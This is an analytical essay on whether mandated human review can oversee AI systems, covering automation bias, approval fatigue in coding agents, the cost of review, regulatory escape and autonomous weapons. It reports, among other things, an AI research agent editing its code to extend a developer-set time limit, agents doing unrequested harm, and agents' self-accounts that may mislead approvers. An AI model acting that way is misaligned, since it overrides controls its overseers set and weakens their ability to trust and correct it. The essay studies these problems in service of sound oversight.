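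Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results fit the same interpretation, because participants considered the algorithm alone less fair even after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants expected each procedure to be. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in Britain on visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable but did little to make up for inaccuracy or high cost. People seemed to value human involvement in its own right rather than as a way to fix a bad system. But when officials had wide discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to limit the human role.

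Critics can object that this demand is easy to exploit, because a company could hire sympathetic reviewers who listen and change nothing. Supporters can answer that someone who loses a job is entitled to an explanation from a person, whether or not that person is more accurate than the software. They are right that accuracy isn't the only legitimate reason for a mandate. But a dismissed worker would probably feel deceived on learning that the reviewer had no power to reconsider, so a mandate that protects dignity still has to give the reviewer time to listen and authority to change the decision.

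The public also wants someone to answer for harm, and mostly wants it to be the company. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 73 per cent agreed that those who build and deploy AI should be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and 71 per cent agreed that AI must not shield its users from responsibility. A mandate that shifted blame from the company to a junior reviewer would only appear to give people the accountability they want.

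Appeals to dignity and accountability do little to help safety advocates argue for rules on AI development. AI development involves no applicant waiting for a hearing, and blaming an engineer after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

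## Whether a required human can control an advanced AI system

A law that requires a human reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer will notice a harmful action. Critics of mandates say that reviewers usually won't, and that better training or design would not help much. The evidence supports the critics when reviewers have to approve a long stream of requests, since they then miss most of the dangerous ones. It supports the critics much less when reviewers see fewer cases and have information of their own. Most of the experiments come from medicine and programming, and none of those described here tested reviewers on a system as capable as the ones safety advocates fear.

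### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the best-documented reason for missing an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

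No real AI system produced those suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases. Researchers in Beijing ran a similar experiment with a working system and got a more encouraging result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with the AI and once without it, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. They still made 290 errors with its help, and in 132 of these (45.5 per cent) the clinician had read the scan correctly alone but gave a wrong answer when the AI did. The researchers attribute those errors to automation bias. Some may be ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians also sometimes misread a scan alone but got it right despite a wrong suggestion from the AI.

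The 45.5 per cent is a share of the errors that remained, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians overruled the AI when it was wrong. According to the study's outcome counts, the AI was wrong in 9.1 per cent of the 8,000 readings, and clinicians still gave the correct diagnosis in about 67 per cent of those. When they read the same scans alone, they were right about 77 per cent of the time, so bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with between 37 and 60 points in the mammogram experiment.

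The clinicians and the AI together also did better than either did alone; the AI by itself was right in about 91 per cent of readings. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, however, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't, often for unclear reasons. A legislature therefore can't assume that adding a person to an AI system will make its decisions either better or worse.

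Preparation may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. The Beijing researchers showed clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand, displayed the system's confidence next to each diagnosis, and told them not to rely on it completely. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists' first ten cases led them to believe that the product was always right. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that preparation caused the gap, but they are some evidence against the claim that training and design hardly matter.

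A warning on its own seems to do less. The Beijing researchers interviewed half of the clinicians afterwards, and all of those interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias arises in the workplace that uses the system and depends on things the developer does not control. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

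### Waiting for an error that rarely comes

Attention also fades when a reviewer goes a long time without finding anything wrong. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking. They made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them.

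Some of this fading is a reasonable response to experience. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, and a careful reviewer rejects 90 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Over 10,000 requests, the reviewer would on average reject about 100 harmless requests and 0.9 harmful ones. More than 99 per cent of the rejections would be false alarms, each holding up a colleague's work. A reviewer who stopped checking and approved everything would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and would look more accurate than the careful one.

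A safer agent requests harmful actions even less often, and Passi and Singh expect rarer ones to be harder for reviewers to catch. It is usually still the better choice. If one action in 100 is harmful and reviewers catch half, 50 harmful actions in every 10,000 get through. If a safer agent requests one harmful action in 10,000 and reviewers catch none, only one gets through. But the safer agent could be a terrible choice if that one action is a catastrophe, which is the case that matters most to safety advocates.

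### Approving request after request

Coding agents rarely make errors, but they make a very large number of requests. Until recently Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

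Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would do the same if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they think harder about plans. However, they may reject a plan only because they want something else built.

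Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study that compared human approval with an automated check. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it judges risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

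The testers also added very little to the classifier, rejecting only six of the 116 commands it would have allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If those testers are typical, a law requiring human approval on top of a good automated check would have almost no effect on safety, and one requiring it instead of the automated check would let far more dangerous commands through.

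Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor record. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so they were missing most of these commands before they had time to get tired. The decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

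The 13.6 per cent may not hold for other reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose company might lose its database. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was obviously dangerous, whereas a real reviewer might face a harmful action that looks routine.

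Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Another AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences between users or their projects could explain some of the gap.

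Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a less worrying account of experienced users. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

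As people learn the tool, they tend to move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and interrupt it when needed. Anthropic plausibly takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but they are weak evidence of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Someone who stops an agent because it has misunderstood the task might not recognise a security risk.

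Anthropic still advises users to check the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. Its classifier missed 7 per cent of the artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic strengthened it in response to them. The testers' results are therefore a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but a much weaker one against requiring approval for only a few.

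### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops gradually, which she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when a person has to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who used to write code now approves it, and gradually loses the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot mistakes. Research they cite found experienced developers taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Newcomers may be worse off, since they may never learn the work they are supposed to check.

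Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and reports no measurements of its own. Some of that research is indirect, including developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows whether someone who has approved an agent's work for two years catches fewer dangerous actions than they did at the start. Finding out would take a long study, and the agents would change several times before it ended.

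They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes many steps and the user must keep track of them all. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are improving quickly. They argue convincingly that supervising an agent is harder than judging a search result, but people may still find easier ways to do it, as some users of Claude Code may have done by approving less and interrupting more.

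Careless approval could also make later systems harder to oversee. Suppose a developer treats each approval as evidence that the agent did well and uses it to train the next version. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary faster than a long one full of doubts, so training favours confident summaries. The next reviewer then has less information to judge the work by and approves even faster. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but don't claim to have observed it. A mandate would generate many more approvals, so the risk would grow unless developers kept careless ones out of the training data.

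The World Economic Forum's article suggests slowing the loss of skill by having people regularly practice without the AI, as pilots must practice without the autopilot. This would be realistic for loan officers or radiologists, who can do the whole job unaided. It is harder to imagine for someone supervising several hundred agents that work faster than any person could.

### Work that is too long or too hard to check

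Even a skilled and alert reviewer may have no practical way to judge an AI system's work. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it, before checking any of it.

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the results fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded.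 They discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Another error was even harder to see. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes a slightly different moment in the fly's movement than its frame shows. An approver who saw only the finished graph would have no reason to object.

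This was fieldwork with one team, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are, but it does show what finding them required. The scientists knew the correct method, had records of what the agent had done, and could take their time because no agent was waiting for their permission to continue. Mandates could guarantee access to records and minimum review times, but reviewers who know the correct method may be harder to find.

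Human expertise may also stop being enough to check an AI system's work. The World Economic Forum's article reports that human experts score about 65 per cent on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. Answering exam questions is different from checking work, and some work is much easier to check than to produce. For example, an engineer who couldn't write a program can still run it to see whether it crashes. But a reviewer deciding whether a new training method will make a model less safe may have no quick test to run, and may be less expert in the subject than the AI system that proposed the method.

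Asking an AI system to explain itself gives the human overseeing it limited help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations of the predictions raised it to 63.9 per cent, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. Any approval rule also becomes weaker if the system can mislead the person approving its actions.

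### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each agent takes 10 consequential actions a day, and a person spends 3 minutes reviewing each action. The reviews would take 15,000 hours a day, enough work for 1,875 full-time reviewers. This assumes those three starting figures and an eight-hour working day with no breaks, meetings or training. Each agent would need half an hour of review a day, so one person could cover 16 agents, regardless of the company's size.

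Whether a company could afford this depends on what its agents do. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, reviews would cost $30 per agent per day. A company might accept that for an agent that does an engineer's job, but not for one that sorts email. Supporters who want mandates to slow automation might welcome the expense. But if the goal is to catch dangerous actions, companies would spend most of the money reviewing harmless ones.

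Reviewing only irreversible actions changes the result greatly. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate came from nearly a million actions, which an AI model classified. But the sample included trivial steps, and irreversible actions are probably more common among consequential ones. The table therefore also shows the result for an assumed share of 10 per cent.

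| Actions that need approval | Reviews a day | Minutes per review | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consequential actions | 300,000 | 3 | 15,000 | 1,875 |
| 10 per cent of them | 30,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 188 |
| 0.8 per cent of them | 2,400 | 3 | 120 | 15 |
| 0.8 per cent, with longer reviews | 2,400 | 30 | 1,200 | 150 |

At the lowest share, the company could spend ten times as long on each decision and still need only 150 reviewers, or one for every 200 agents. So humans can't approve everything at scale, but they can approve a short list of decisions.

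But a short list does not solve the problem of rare errors. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each action handles 160 a day. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, that reviewer will see a harmful one about every 62 working days. With 30-minute reviews, the interval would be about two and a half years. It would be shorter if harmful actions are more common among the irreversible ones, as they may be, but reviewers would probably still need planted errors to stay in practice.

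The list would also miss reversible actions that weaken a safeguard. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. That edit would not have needed approval because it was reversible, even though the limit was one of the developers' controls on the system.

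At present, people seem to be less involved when agents do harder work. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Some of the complex tasks involved finding unknown security flaws in software, where a harmful action could also do the most damage. A mandate limited to such work would at least require reviewers where companies are least likely to use them voluntarily.

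### Where people do catch errors

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human software maintainer rejected an AI agent's malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, and their position differs from that of someone clicking through permission requests. Proposed code normally stays out of the project until a maintainer accepts it, so delay doesn't reduce safety. Maintainers also know the project, expect to reject some submissions, and don't need to approve a change to finish a task of their own. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would succeed, but it does show that a human reviewer can stop a harmful agent.

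The clinicians who read knee scans had some of the same advantages. They could see the scan, so they did not depend on the AI's account of it, and many of them were used to diagnosing such injuries. The AI's suggestions were also wrong in about one case in eleven, which probably kept the clinicians alert. People approving an agent's actions, however, usually see a command or a summary that the agent wrote, and may go months without seeing a dangerous action.

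Good design can make up for some of this. In the fruit-fly laboratory, when the agent classified leg movements, the lead researcher first looked at a graph of two leg tips instead of trying to follow everything the agent did. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should move in opposite directions. If they did not, he knew that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could not have seen from the graph the labels that were off by one frame, but he could rule out a whole class of errors in seconds.

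Designers can also hide advice that is likely to mislead. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The Beijing researchers estimated that hiding the system's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this by recombining their existing results and did not run a new test on clinicians. The method is harder to apply to actions than to advice, because a clinician can diagnose a knee without the AI, but an approver has nothing to decide until the agent proposes something.

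Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that suit agents better. Reviewers could judge a complete piece of work instead of fifty separate commands. Employers could rotate reviewers, limit their hours, and make sure the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody yet knows how much they would improve on the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers achieved. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, so companies may not adopt them unless a law or a customer requires it.

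Safety advocates would most want to reserve for people such steps in AI development as starting a large training run or changing a safety test. These look more like a maintainer's decisions than like permission requests, because there would be few of them and the developer could usually wait a day. Human approval is therefore more promising there than in most offices. But an approver who can check how much computing power a training run will use and which tests will follow it may still miss the danger, because they may have no way of knowing what the resulting model will be able to do.

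## Whether companies and states would escape a mandate

Critics of mandates predict that companies will engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that a stricter rule no longer applies. They also predict that governments will postpone or loosen their rules when rivals do without them. A mandate would then offer no protection, however good the human reviewers were. The critics' case is weakest for ordinary commercial decisions, because a company can rarely escape such a rule without giving up its customers. It is stronger for AI development, and strongest for weapons, where the main military powers have resisted a binding requirement since campaigners began asking for one in 2013.

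### What a rule attaches to

A law covers an activity only if the activity has some connection to the place that made the law. Suppose a bank in New York uses a model on computers in Ireland to refuse a loan to a woman in Paris. An EU rule could cover the refusal because the applicant is in the EU, or because the computers are. The bank could avoid a rule based on the computers' location by moving them to New York, but that wouldn't help it avoid a rule based on the applicant's location.

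| What the rule attaches to | Example | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected | The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it | Stop serving those people |
| The product | A California transparency law covers AI systems that people can use in the state and that have over a million monthly users | Withdraw the product or stay below the threshold |
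| The company | California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers of the most capable models with revenue above $500 million | Do the work in a smaller company |
| The place of work | California requires a permit to test self-driving cars on its roads | Do the work elsewhere |

Legislators can block some of these ways of escaping a mandate. Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape the law by moving its training runs to a small subsidiary.

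Most human-in-the-loop laws apply based on where the affected people are. State employment law normally covers people who work in the state, so it would still cover a San Diego warehouse that rented computers in Nevada to decide whom to fire. The EU's AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output in the EU. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, expects that most global companies will have to comply with the Act's oversight duties.

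Rules on AI development are easier to escape, because developers don't have to train a model in the country where they sell it. A legislature could require a person's approval for each large training run in the country's data centres, but a developer could send the job over a network to another country if it found enough chips there. Applying the rule to the company would work better, because moving a headquarters and hundreds of researchers is slow, and many of the researchers would refuse to go.

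The legislature could also ban the sale of any model whose developer had skipped the required approvals. A developer that wanted American or European customers could not avoid the ban by training the model abroad. But the ban would not prevent harm inside the company before the model went on sale. The AI Act has a similar gap, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

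### What leaving costs

Suppose a law requires human review of a lender's 1 million decisions a year. At $2 per review, complying costs $2 million a year. If the law applies only where the software runs, and moving the software costs $500,000, the lender will probably move it, because the savings would cover the move in three months.

If the law instead applies to any lender serving these borrowers, the lender can escape it only by giving them up. If they bring in $5 million a year, leaving would cost the lender $5.5 million in the first year and save $2 million on reviews, so the lender stays and pays for the reviews.

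The value of the market also limits how much a legislature can demand. At $60 an hour, $2 buys two minutes of a reviewer's time. A law requiring ten minutes would cost the lender $10 million a year, twice what the market is worth, and the lender would leave unless it could pass the cost on to borrowers. California can therefore require more careful review than a small state can.

Companies may find it cheaper to move the review abroad. If the law doesn't specify where the reviewer works, the lender could send its cases to a foreign contractor who charges 20 cents for each. It would keep its customers, comply with the law and spend $200,000 instead of $2 million, but at that price the review would probably be a formality.

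### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber, for example, moved its self-driving cars to escape a rule. In 2016, California required companies to get a permit before testing such cars on public roads. Permit holders had to keep a trained driver in the car and report every crash and every time the driver had to take over.

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. Before it relocated, the company argued that the permit rule didn't apply because its cars always had someone monitoring them, and the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them.

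The state's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected this argument and, a week later, revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. A permit cost only $150, and 20 companies already had one, but Uber put its cars on trucks to Arizona the day after the revocation. Arizona required no such permit, and its governor publicly welcomed the company.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the system repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second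 delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. It also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes whenever its own system was driving.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of those seconds. Htin, who uses the case to illustrate the moral crumple zone, writes that Vasquez was streaming a television show. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The safety board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor supervision of drivers and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

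Uber settled with Herzberg's family. One Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Critics can fairly say that a company moved an AI system out of a regulator's reach within days, and that a human whose whole job was to prevent harm did not prevent it. But the move may not have caused the death. California also required a driver in the car and set no standard for the braking software, so the same car could have killed someone in San Francisco. California did require reports, which might have alerted its regulators to the problems.

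Uber was also unusual in resisting California's rule, which the 20 other companies had accepted. Uber itself got a permit in March 2017 and returned to the state with a few cars. Testing was easy to move because Uber needed suitable roads more than it needed any particular city's passengers. An AI developer about to start a training run is much closer to that position than a lender with a million borrowers.

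### The strictest rule everywhere

Companies sometimes follow the strictest market's rule everywhere instead of relocating to avoid it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the EU makes the rule. For example, after the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed its new iPhones worldwide. This tends to happen when the strict market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions would cost more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

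Human review doesn't fit that pattern well, because a company pays for it again with every decision. Suppose 200,000 of the lender's million borrowers live in states that require review. Reviewing only their applications costs $400,000. Even if running two procedures adds $100,000, the total is far less than the $2 million it would cost to review everyone. The lender would switch to reviewing everyone only if the laws covered more than 95 per cent of its borrowers, because reviewing the remaining borrowers, fewer than 50,000, would then cost less than running a second procedure.

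American states are far from a common mandate. California, Colorado, New York, Texas and Virginia have all passed laws that give people some role in automated decisions, but the laws cover different sectors and have different requirements. Their spread does show that one state's law doesn't deter other states from passing their own.

Requirements on how a developer builds a system are more likely to spread across borders than requirements for human approval. Once a developer has built the override and stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for, including them for customers in Brazil costs almost nothing, and maintaining a second version without them would be extra work. Brazilian companies would not have to train anyone to use them. Still, advocates who want a law to have effects abroad have a reason to prefer design requirements.

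### Governments that change their minds

A company that can't leave a jurisdiction can lobby to change the law there. Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those for systems used in employment and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will start in August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply until the technical standards were ready. This is a reasonable point, since nobody has settled how to test an overseer.

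The EU has kept human oversight. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't in fact overturn a system's output does not take that system out of the high-risk class. But for another year, customers who want to know whether a company's human oversight is real will have to get assurances by contract.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, including the general restriction on decisions made "solely" by machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, loosened that restriction. It lets organisations automate many more significant decisions, as long as they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without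 "meaningful human involvement", so organisations can no longer avoid the rules just by having a clerk sign off on a machine's decision.

In the United States, the main threat to state laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national framework and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order signalled an intention to preempt (override) state laws with federal law, but Orzechowski and colleagues point out that it could not do so by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

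States kept legislating the following year. California enacted its "No Robo Bosses" law, and Colorado adopted detailed rules on human review, although xAI's lawsuit is delaying Colorado's enforcement. Federal preemption would not necessarily be a setback either. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national mandate, companies could not escape it by moving to another state. The risk for advocates is a federal law that cancels the state rules without replacing them.

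An agency can weaken its own rules without a vote. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits. A revised directive keeps that ban but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including its prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons, and a waiver can't break the law or governmentwide policy. The department also used to require oversight of any AI that affected people's safety or rights, but now requires it only when the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An official could try to avoid oversight by arguing that a score was only one consideration among many.

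These changes suggest that governments will postpone or narrow human oversight requirements more readily than they will repeal them. This is somewhat reassuring for a union, which can try again next year, but less so for people who think dangerous AI may arrive before the postponed requirements take effect.

### Rival armies

A state can't move away from a rule as Uber did, but it can refuse to accept one. The longest campaign for a human decision-maker concerns autonomous weapons. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which asked for meaningful human control, meaning that a person understands the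 use of force and truly decides on it.

American policy on these weapons is slightly older than the campaign, so campaigners can't claim it as a victory. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. An officer might meet that standard by switching on a missile-defence system that then fires by itself.

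Even that standard may change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, as AP reported in *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter in which the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

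The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Some members of Congress want firmer guarantees. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The polls on lethal force suggest that the public supported his position.

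Armies resist human-in-the-loop mandates because waiting for approval can put them at a disadvantage. Suppose 30 drones approach a base within a minute, and an officer needs eight seconds to approve each interception. The officer can approve only seven, while a system that fires without approval can try to stop all 30. The size of the disadvantage depends on what the enemy builds, since requiring approval would matter very little against one slow aircraft. Jamming adds to the disadvantage, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an operator's permission.

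Both armies might be better off if they kept humans in the loop, but neither can check whether the other has done so. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change overnight. The war in Ukraine has shown how much drones matter. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, and reports that the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026.

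### What the weapons campaign has won

Most governments now support some kind of international rule. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In October 2026 a stronger text calling for negotiations on a legal instrument won 163 votes. Five states opposed it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

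General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so the campaign has put most of its effort into the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so one country can block anything. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the ICRC asked for a legal instrument by 2026. The members responded by letting a group of government experts meet for ten days a year, with no commitment to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called this result the lowest common denominator.

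In March 2026 the experts' draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That is already weaker than meaningful human control, since a government can argue that its context calls for very little. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, but only after further cuts. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, the United States and Russia got negotiators to remove requirements that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike and that weapons operate predictably and reliably. The verification requirement was the closest thing in the draft to a human-in-the-loop mandate.

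The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord over the next two years. The experts may recommend what legal form the accord should take, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

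Campaigners against autonomous weapons have persuaded more than 160 governments to vote for negotiations, and they have made human control the standard that even the Pentagon claims to meet. They haven't obtained a binding international requirement that a person decide whether to attack. Their work may still have delayed some weapons, since governments that expect criticism can be slower to deploy them, but nobody can measure that delay. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts, though not widely.

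The willing states could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it would not have to sign it. States that did sign might also leave if they felt threatened by a rival. Several European countries that had destroyed their landmine stockpiles under the 1997 ban have recently withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia.

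### A supplier that set conditions

A company can try to require human control through a contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In early March 2026 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the government keep the company's products out of military contracts.

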